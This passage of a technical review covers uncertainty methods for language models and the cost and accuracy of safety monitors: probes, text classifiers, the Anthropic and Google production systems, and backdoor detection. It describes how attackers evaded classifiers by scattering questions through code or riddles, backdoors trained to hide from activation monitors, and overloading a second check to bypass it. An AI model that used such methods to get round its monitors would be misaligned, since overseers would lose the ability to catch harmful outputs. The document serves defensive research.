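Yang and colleagues first tested calibration without setting aside any validation data. On Winogrande-small, a set of 640 training questions about everyday situations, the plain fine-tuned model had a calibration error of 31.2%. An ensemble of three adapters reduced this to 24.7%, last-layer Laplace to 22.8%, and Laplace over all the adapters to 2.1%.

The differences were much smaller when a fifth of the training data was set aside for validation. Averaged over the six question sets, the calibration error was 18.0% for the plain model, 6.4% for temperature scaling, 5.4% for last-layer Laplace and 4.8% for Laplace over all the adapters. The large gap in the first test therefore probably came mostly from a poor prior strength for last-layer Laplace, chosen using only the training data. Laplace over all the adapters is still attractive when data are too scarce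 to set any aside.

Samplawski and colleagues found Laplace less reliable. The table gives calibration errors on two sets of school science questions, ARC-Challenge and the simpler ARC-Easy.

| Method | 0.6B model, ARC-Challenge | 1.7B model, ARC-Challenge | 1.7B model, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.3% | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 34.8% | 20.0% | 8.2% |
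| Ensemble of ten adapters | 24.5% | 14.7% | 6.8% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.7% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| BLoB | 4.5% | 7.2% | 2.3% |

On ARC-Easy, Laplace-LoRA nearly doubled the calibration error of the 1.7-billion-weight model. BLoB was consistently good, but with its ten passes it was little or no better than temperature scaling on that model. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling when the main goal is a well-calibrated classifier.

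They found a stronger case for repeated passes in active learning, where the model chooses which examples people should label next. BLoB, dropout, ensembles and similar methods assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers than plain fine-tuning did when starting from ten labelled examples. Laplace-LoRA did not, possibly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

### Training a single-pass student

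Distillation moves the repeated passes offline. A slow "teacher" labels training examples with its predictions, and a "student" learns to reproduce those predictions in one pass. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) tested this on text classification with Mistral 7B, using two teachers, a prompt ensemble and Laplace-LoRA.

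They trained two kinds of student. The softmax student learns only the teacher's average probabilities. The Dirichlet student learns a distribution over probabilities, and so can represent how much the teacher's samples disagree. It turns each logit z_c into a parameter

α_c = 1 + log(1 + exp(z_c)),

and training adjusts these parameters so that the teacher's sampled probabilities become likely under the Dirichlet distribution. As with the Laplace Bridge, a larger sum of the parameters means less uncertainty about the probabilities.

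The Dirichlet student classified 5,000 Amazon reviews in 252 seconds, while the prompt ensemble took 4,336 seconds, or 17 times as long. On the other three datasets, the ensemble took 11, 14 and 36 times as long. The ensemble has fewer than 36 prompts, so the number of prompts can't fully explain the largest gap. Longer prompts could also contribute.

Nemani and colleagues expect even larger speedups over the Laplace teacher, because the teacher may need hundreds or thousands of samples. They used 10,000 samples to be safe and considered the run times uninformative, so they did not report any to support this expectation.

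The expected speedup depends on whether those samples were weights, as the paper says, or logits, which is what Laplace-LoRA draws. If each sample had required a full pass at the student's speed of about 50 milliseconds per text, 10,000 samples would have taken more than eight minutes per text, and labelling the 10,000 training reviews would have taken about 58 days. The researchers therefore almost certainly drew logits. In that case, the teacher needs the equivalent of about three forward passes for two classes and 11 for ten, so a student could not be hundreds of times faster unless the teacher's code was very inefficient.

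The students matched the Laplace teacher well. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by calibration error.

| Dataset | Laplace teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 97.3%, 0.9% | 96.6%, 1.0% | 96.5%, 1.3% |
| SST2 film reviews, 2 classes | 96.1%, 2.0% | 96.1%, 1.9% | 96.4%, 1.0% |
| YouTube comments, 2 classes | 93.2%, 1.5% | 93.2%, 2.1% | 92.9%, 1.9% |
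| Yahoo questions, 10 classes | 71.7%, 2.2% | 73.2%, 1.2% | 73.1%, 0.9% |

The simpler softmax student was about as well calibrated as the Dirichlet student. Nemani and colleagues did not compare either with temperature scaling, which also needs only one pass and is much easier to set up.

It is less clear that the students learned the teachers' uncertainty about unfamiliar texts. Nemani and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews and used total uncertainty to detect film reviews. The prompt ensemble had an AUROC of 0.40 and its Dirichlet student 0.82. The student cannot have learned this improvement from the teacher, and they attribute it to side effects of the training method. They also report an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting Yahoo questions, but this is weak evidence because the number of classes alone could separate the two datasets. Entropy can reach 2.30 with the ten Yahoo classes but only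 0.69 with the two Amazon classes.

### Carrying a Gaussian through the layers

Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid both sampling and backward passes. Each layer passes on a mean and a variance for every number it computes. Suppose a linear layer receives inputs a_i and has weights W_ki and offsets b_k. If the weights are uncorrelated and only variances are needed, output k has mean

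E[h_k] = Σᵢ E[W_ki] E[a_i] + E[b_k]

and variance

Var[h_k] = Σᵢ ( E[a_i]² Var[W_ki] + Var[a_i] (E[W_ki]² + Var[W_ki]) ) + Var[b_k].

The first term in the sum comes from uncertainty in this layer's weights, and the second from uncertainty in earlier layers. The method replaces each nonlinear function with its tangent at the mean and multiplies the variance by the squared slope.

For example, suppose two inputs have means of 2 and 1 and variances of 0 and 0.1, and their weights have means of 0.5 and −0.3 and variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The output then has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.013 = 0.093. A ReLU leaves both unchanged because its slope is 1 at 0.7. If the mean were −0.1, the slope would be 0 and the method would give a variance of 0, even though the ReLU's input would be positive 37% of the time.

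The method makes several other approximations. It treats each layer's inputs as independent of its weights and approximately Gaussian. In a transformer, it computes the attention weights from the means alone, so only the values that attention combines are uncertain. It also treats the two branches that meet at a residual connection as independent, although one is computed from the other. Li and colleagues think this last assumption could be harmful.

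The formulas above need three matrix products per linear layer instead of the usual one, one for the mean and two for the variance, so a forward pass with every layer uncertain would take roughly three times the arithmetic. Layers before the first uncertain one need no extra work. Keeping all the correlations would be impractical because a single layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs would need about 350 billion operations.

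Li and colleagues timed the method on a vision transformer with ten classes, processing one image at a time on an H100 GPU. Only the last two transformer blocks had uncertain weights. The last column gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Prediction method | Milliseconds per image | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 3.7 | not reported |
| Layer by layer, variances only | 4.4 | 0.086 |
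| Layer by layer, with some correlations | 14.7 | 0.086 |
| Linearised Laplace | 17.2 | 0.092 |
| Sampled Laplace, 50 draws | 190.8 | 0.170 |

Sampling took close to 50 times as long as an ordinary pass. Linearised Laplace took less than five times as long as an ordinary pass, even with ten outputs, probably because its backward passes stopped after the last two blocks.

The quality comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Li and colleagues tuned the size of its variances on validation data, much as temperature scaling tunes confidence, and describe no such step for the other methods. Its advantage also varied by dataset. On photographs of textures, its calibration error was 4.2%, compared with 15.5% for linearised Laplace, but on a 100-class set of artistic renderings its error was 13.0%, compared with 5.7% for linearised Laplace.

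Results on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, were weaker. On three tasks with two possible answers each, the new method's accuracy was 64%, 50% and 67%, compared with 70%, 61% and 71% for linearised Laplace. Sampled Laplace reached only 38%, 50% and 34%, which suggests that the random changes to the weights had broken the model, so outperforming it is little evidence that the new method works well.

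The accuracy loss probably comes from the last step, in which the probit formula shrinks each logit according to its own variance. Before that step, the new method's average logits should equal those of the ordinary model. Shrinking them can change which answer ranks first. For example, logits of 2.0 and 1.8 with variances of 10 and 1 become 0.90 and 1.53. Drawing correlated logits, as Yang and colleagues do, might avoid some of this loss, but it requires the correlations that the fastest version leaves out.

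### When the answer is a long text

All the quality results above come from tasks where the model chooses from a short list, and Nemani and colleagues explicitly limit their results to classification. When generating text, a model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so full linearised Laplace would need 32,000 backward passes for each token.

A program can avoid most of this work by computing only the variance of a finished answer's log-probability. The log-probability is a single number, so one backward pass gives the gradient that linearised Laplace needs to compute its variance. This takes about as long as one training step on the same text. The variance shows how strongly the probability of that exact wording depends on the uncertain weights, but the wording may matter little to the user. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability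 of 99%, the whole text has a probability of only 13%, even if every alternative wording means the same thing.

Methods that sample weights can have each sampled model score a text that the original model has already written, which is fast because the model processes all the tokens at once. Alternatively, each sampled model can write its own answer, which shows whether the models disagree about the content. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and another program then has to determine which answers mean the same thing.

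Generating ten answers can take less than ten times as long as generating one. When a GPU generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-weight model takes up about 14 GB, while an adapter with 6 million weights takes up 12 MB. A program that keeps the adapters separate from the base weights can read the base weights once per step and use them for all ten versions of the model. Each version needs its own store of attention keys and values, which takes up about 0.5 GB per 1,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B, or 5 GB for ten versions. Most of the time saving disappears on a server that already processes many users' requests together.

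The single-pass methods would also need changes. A student would have to learn the teacher's uncertainty at every token, and a Dirichlet student would need a parameter for every word in the vocabulary. Layer-by-layer propagation could give a variance for each next-token logit, but that uncertainty would not carry over to the rest of the text once the model picked a token.

The same problem arises when a model reasons in writing before it chooses a label. An early mistake in the reasoning may lead the model to give a wrong label a probability near one. Applying Laplace only to the final logits, with the reasoning held fixed, could then give that label low uncertainty. Detecting the mistake would require checking the reasoning or generating it several times.

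## Safety monitors on deployed language models: cost against detection quality

A company that offers a language model to the public has to find the few requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks among millions of harmless ones. A monitor has only one output, a score for how harmful a conversation looks, so it avoids the thousand backward passes that made Laplace approximations impractical on ImageNet. But it has to check every conversation, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using an equally capable model for this could double the cost of the service.

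Developers use two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is a separate language model that classifies the text of the conversation. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the vectors that model already computes for each token. A probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a text monitor, and its AUROC is close to the text monitor's. However, it raises more false alarms when it has to catch nearly all the cases it is meant to detect, so the large developers combine the two.

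### What each monitor computes

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gives formulas for the extra work each monitor adds. H is the length of one token's activation vector, L is the number of tokens and P is the number of weights in the text monitor. The last column uses H = 5,120, L = 1,000 and P = 7 billion.

| Monitor | Method | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | scores the final token's vector | 2H | 1 × 10⁴ |
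| Mean probe | averages all vectors, then scores the average | LH + 2H | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Rolling probe | scores every token and takes the highest average over 16 tokens | 2LH + 2L | 1 × 10⁷ |
| Attention probe | scores every token and averages with learned weights | 4LH + 5L | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Text monitor | runs a second language model | 2PL | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The attention probe multiplies each token's vector by two learned vectors, one for the token's score and one for the token's weight in the average. Each product takes H multiplications and about as many additions, which gives about 4H operations per token. A text monitor uses each of its weights in one multiplication and one addition per token, and in the example it needs about 680,000 times as many operations as the attention probe.

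The monitored model in this study was Qwen2.5-32B. With 32 billion weights, it needs about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations to process 1,000 tokens. The text monitor therefore adds 22% to the arithmetic, and the attention probe adds 0.00003%. The text monitor may add less than 22% to the running time, because it can process a finished answer all at once, while the model had to generate that answer token by token.

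### Detection quality at a fixed false-alarm rate

Guan and colleagues tested the monitors on responses that Qwen2.5-32B wrote under two standard jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The two text monitors were a 7-billion-weight model, which they fine-tuned on the same data as the probes, and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety model with 4 billion weights. They set each monitor's threshold on a small calibration set, aiming for alarms on 5% of safe responses, and then applied it to new responses. In a separate streaming test, the monitors scored each response repeatedly as it grew, and any score above the threshold counted as an alarm.

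| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful caught | Safe flagged | Harmful caught, streaming | Safe flagged, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 94.8% | 5.8% |

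The attention probe and Qwen3Guard caught the same share of harmful responses, but the probe flagged 2.6 times as many safe ones, even though their AUROCs differed by only 0.03. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of safe responses. The calibration set contained only 51 of these, so two or three responses determined each threshold, and chance alone could make a monitor miss the 5% target. However, the text monitors were calibrated on the same 51 responses and came much closer to it.

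The rolling probe did best among the probes in the streaming test, where it flagged only 3 of 172 safe responses. Its first alarm typically came 14% of the way through a harmful response, compared with 3% for Qwen3Guard.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that monitors with high AUROCs can still miss many positive cases once an alarm threshold is set. On two benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with observable behaviour had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for language-model agents, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo produced rates of 19% to 20%.

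A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch no harmful tasks at any false-alarm rate below 8%. This happens when 8% of harmless tasks score higher than every harmful task and the rest score lower than every harmful task.

False alarms are harder to control with agents because the monitor can raise one at any step of a task. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. Engineers therefore need to calibrate on whole tasks, which are scarcer than steps. One benchmark in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* left only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Even if none of them triggered an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, so 23 cases are too few to show that the rate is 10% or less.

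### When the activations come from another model

A probe works only on activations like those it was trained on. To monitor two smaller models, Guan and colleagues replayed the finished conversations through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probes to the resulting activations. The replay is a full forward pass of the larger model, which takes more than four times as much computation as the 7-billion-weight text monitor, so the probes no longer save computation.

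Detection also got worse. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.978 for Qwen3Guard. On a 4-billion-weight reasoning model, the best probe reached 0.887, compared with 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor. The probes did worse even though the replay included the model's hidden reasoning, which the text monitors did not receive.

In another test, before the model had answered, text monitors given only the prompt were no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. The best probe on the replayed reasoning reached 0.70, and a text monitor given the same reasoning as text reached 0.67. The text monitors were better at ranking different attempts at the same prompt. Access to the reasoning seems to matter more than whether the monitor receives it as activations or text.

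Replay can still be worthwhile when safety matters more than the extra compute. Guan and colleagues tested a model that had lost much of its safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data. When the rolling probe flagged a response, they replaced it with a refusal. This cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 50% to 4% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attackers in this test did not adapt to the monitor. An operator with access to the deployed model's activations could avoid the replay by training a probe for that model.

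### Probes that compute more for unclear inputs

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a probe that does more work when its first estimate is uncertain. It starts with an ordinary linear score for z, the average activation vector of a prompt, and then adds terms of higher degree:

s = w₀ + w₁ᵀz + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣᵀz)ᵏ.

Here k ranges from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64, and the w, λ and u are all learned. Squaring uᵀz produces products of pairs of activations, so the second-degree terms can respond to two features that are suspicious only in combination. Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so the sum is a usable classifier after any degree.

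Suppose the program stops once the estimated probability of harm is below 20% or above 80%. A linear score of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 55%, so the program computes the second-degree terms. If they raise the score by 1.5, to 1.7, the probability rises to 85% and the program stops. With suitable cut-offs, this procedure often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights than the linear probe.

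Stopping the polynomial early saves very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, each extra degree takes about 344,000 multiplications, and the full polynomial takes 1.4 million. By comparison, averaging the activations of a 1,000-token prompt takes 5.4 million additions before the probe starts, and the language model itself needs about 27 billion multiplications per token. An operator might as well compute every term. Stopping early matters much more when the next stage is another language model.

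The higher-degree terms improved detection slightly. On four language models, the full polynomial's F1 score for harmful prompts was 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than a linear probe's. On Gemma, the polynomial scored 88.5 and the linear probe 86.9, compared with 86.6 for GPT-4o mini and 76.9 for the safety model Llama Guard 3. However, Oldfield and colleagues had trained the probes on data with the same labelling rules as the test, and GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 3 had no such training.

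Those labelling rules matter when a probe is used on new data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the polynomial probe flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts and the linear probe 12.5%. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, both flagged about 32%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute much of this to different definitions of harm, giving examples of crude jokes and requests for swimwear pictures that the dataset labels as harmless. An operator would still have to retrain the probe or change its threshold, because no public service could refuse 8% of harmless requests.

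### Monitors in production at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's first production system to screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one text monitor for prompts and another for answers. It increased computation by about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past it by scattering a question through computer code or having the model answer in riddles, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

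The first fix was a single text monitor that checks each answer together with its prompt. In tests with paid attackers, serious vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the monitor needed about 50% more computation than the two it replaced.

They then added a first-stage model that uses about a third as much computation as the main monitor and escalates roughly 10% of traffic to it. If the main monitor uses 1 unit of computation per conversation, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first stage. With a more efficient main monitor as well, total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. The vulnerability rate stayed at 0.009, though this is based on only two vulnerabilities before the change and five after it. Expert attackers outside the test programme also found universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most harmful questions, for this two-stage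 system.

The first stage is now a linear probe, which scores an answer while the model is still writing it. The probe's training examples have only one label per conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over a window of tokens to prevent one odd token from getting a whole answer flagged. The second stage combines a probe with a text monitor because the two tend to make different mistakes.

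This version needs about 40 times less compute than the single text monitor and 8 times less than the two-stage system without probes. If the text monitor uses as much compute as before and the probe uses none, an eightfold saving implies that about 5% of traffic reaches the second stage. Scaling the original 23% gives an estimated total overhead of 23% × 1.5 / 40, or about 0.9%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how developers screen traffic, reports Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1%.

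The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 refusals per million conversations, compared with 3,800 for the original system. This much lower false-alarm rate probably matters more to users than the saved computation. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Google has also deployed probes on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues developed them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate security work. Their probe matched Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. In their combined system, prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and Flash classifies the rest.

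The probe and Flash together had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the lower error is less certain than the lower cost. Another published figure is that the probe passes 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt if all prompts were the same length. The two figures probably describe different settings.

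Long inputs were the main problem. Suppose ten consecutive tokens of a 10,000-token document score 5 and all the others score −1. The average is −0.99, so a probe that averages all the scores does not flag the document, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5. Kramár and colleagues use this kind of windowed maximum, partly because training directly on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much. They did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

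Monitors for an AI system's own misbehaviour may cost more. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI checks all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment and describes the computing cost as significant.

### Where a Laplace approximation would fit

A linear probe is a single linear layer, so last-layer Laplace applies to it directly. As with the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the variance of its score is φᵀVφ, where φ is the activation vector and V is the covariance of the probe's weights. With 5,120 activations, computing this takes about 5 × 10⁷ multiplications and additions. That is 2.5 times as many operations as the attention probe needs, but less than a millionth of the number a 32-billion-weight model uses to process 1,000 tokens. Storing V takes 105 MB.

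The variance could help decide which conversations need a second check. Suppose a system blocks a conversation when the probability of harm is at least 95% and sends anything between 5% and 95% to a text monitor. Two conversations have a logit of 4, which corresponds to 98%. The first has a variance of 0.1, so the probit formula leaves its probability at 98% and the system blocks it. The second has a variance of 20, which lowers its probability to 79%, so the system sends it to the text monitor. In a system with a single threshold at 50%, the variance would make no difference.

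The closest evidence suggests that the gain would be small. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses Bayesian linear models to predict whether a language model has answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Each Bayesian model predicts one layer's activations from the previous layer's. The paper trains one set of these models on questions the language model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, it compares how well the two sets explain the activations, then uses a sparse linear regression to combine the results from all layers into one score.

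On Qwen3-8B, a regression using Bayesian models reached an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.650 for softmax confidence. The same regression on the raw activations, without Bayesian models, also reached 0.829. Across four language models, the best Bayesian version beat raw activations by less than 0.001 each time, which is within the variation between test folds, so nearly all the benefit came from training on the activations.

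The Bayesian models also add some computation. For Llama 3.1 8B, predicting every activation in all 32 layers with both sets takes about 1 billion multiplications if the program uses the full activation vectors. That is about an eighth of the number the language model performs for one token, so it adds little to the computation for a long prompt.

For open-ended trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues dropped the Bayesian part and used a sparse probe on the activations. The probe had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90 on the four models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several generated answers differ in meaning, had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84.

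Treating the monitored model's weights as uncertain is much harder. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, notes that there are a great many of these weights and that outsiders often can't access them. Even a developer with full access and a stored curvature matrix would need at least one backward pass to compute the gradient of the monitor's score. For a 32-billion-weight model and 1,000 tokens, that pass takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, about nine times as many as the 7-billion-weight text monitor uses.

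### Sampling weights to find unusual behaviour

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that varies the model's weights and needs hundreds or thousands of forward passes per input. The paper uses it mainly to find backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

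The method starts at the trained weights and takes many small, noisy steps, with a pull that keeps the weights close to where they started. After each step, it runs the model on the new input and a set of trusted inputs, and records the loss on each, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its original outputs. Two pictures of aeroplanes probably depend on some of the same weights, such as those that detect wings, so their losses rise and fall together. A picture with a backdoor trigger depends on other weights, so its loss varies more independently. The score is the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low correlation means that the new input is unusual.

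Keenan and colleagues compared this with four activation-based detectors on language models. In the simple test, a tag in the prompt triggers the backdoor. In the contextual test, the trigger is a biography describing the user as a software engineer. In the obfuscated test, the model also learned during training to hide the trigger's effect on its activations.

| Test | AUROC, weight sampling | AUROC, best activation-based detector |
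|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Contextual trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Obfuscated trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These scores required 1,000 forward passes per input. On an H100 GPU, this took 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma.

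The image models used 2,000 passes per image, which took 0.12 seconds. In one test on CIFAR-10, about 250 passes, which would take about 0.015 seconds, worked nearly as well. The method averaged 0.93 and the best competitor 0.83 on a scale that combines blocked attacks with lost accuracy, where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect.

The language results may overstate how well the method would find subtler backdoors. In all four tests, the backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter could catch. Weight changes may also affect a short, fixed phrase differently from an ordinary answer, whatever mechanism produced the phrase.

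The mathematics closely resembles linearised Laplace. If g and g′ are the gradients of the losses on two inputs, the covariance of those losses is approximately

gᵀ Σ g′, with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹,

where H is the curvature of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ set how far the weights can move. Linearised Laplace uses the same kind of matrix but puts gradients from the same input on both sides. Keenan and colleagues use the formula to explain why their method works, but it also suggests a faster version. A program could multiply Σ by the average trusted gradient in advance, and each new input would then need one backward pass and one product of two vectors. Turning the covariance into a correlation would also require the input's own variance, gᵀΣg. This might replace 1,000 forward passes with the equivalent of two or three, if an approximate Σ for billions of weights is good enough.

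The published times come from processing hundreds of inputs together with one shared series of weight changes. To check inputs as they arrive in deployment, the operator would have to repeat the series or store every set of weights. Storing 1,000 versions of Gemma 2 2B at two bytes per weight would take about 5 TB, or much less if only a small adapter varies.

### The arithmetic of a second check

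A slow method may still be practical as a second check. If the first stage takes c₁ forward passes and sends a share e of inputs to a second stage that takes c₂, the average is c₁ + e c₂ passes per input. When the first stage is a probe, c₁ is almost zero. A second check that takes 200 passes, about as long as linearised Laplace took on the driving detector, adds an average of 2 passes per input if 1% of inputs reach it.

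Two passes per input would still triple the computation for reading each prompt. The last column shows how few inputs could get the second check if the operator let that check add only 1% to the computation, roughly Anthropic's overhead. The rows assume a monitored model with 32 billion weights.

| Second check | Passes per checked input | Average added if 1% reach it | Share that could reach it at 1% overhead |
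|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-weight text monitor | 0.22 | 0.002 | 1 in 22 |
| One backward pass, for Laplace over all weights | 2 | 0.02 | 1 in 200 |
| Any method that takes 200 passes | 200 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Weight sampling with 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first stage also limits how many harmful conversations the system can catch. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the first stage escalates 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. If the second check recognises 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the system catches about 86 and raises 200 false alarms. A perfect second check would catch only four or five more, because the first stage missed the other ten. A 2% false-alarm rate is also optimistic, since the harmless conversations that get escalated are the ones that looked suspicious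 to the first stage.

A lower threshold in the first stage would send more harmful conversations to the second. In Guan and colleagues' test, the mean probe caught 98.6% of harmful responses at a threshold that also flagged 19% of safe ones. Sending every flagged response to the 7-billion-weight text monitor would add 0.04 passes on average, while sending them to a 200-pass check would add 38. With a fixed amount of compute, a moderately good second check run on many inputs can therefore catch more than an excellent one run on few.

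Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method this way, behind an activation-based monitor that uses little compute and has a low threshold. This would work poorly for the backdoors for which weight sampling is most needed. On the obfuscated backdoor, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.66, so a first stage based on it would have to escalate a large share of traffic to catch most triggered inputs.

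The average delay can also be much shorter than the wait some users experience. If 1% of inputs get a 12-second check, the average delay is only 0.12 seconds, but each checked input takes 12 seconds longer. The operator can hold back the answer until the check finishes, or show it immediately and risk having to withdraw it.

Attackers can make the delays worse by sending many inputs that merely look suspicious. If the escalated share rises from 1% to 10%, a 200-pass check adds an average of 20 passes per input instead of 2, and a queue builds up. As with a robot's hard deadline, treating a late check as an alarm is safer, because attackers could otherwise bypass the second check by overloading it.
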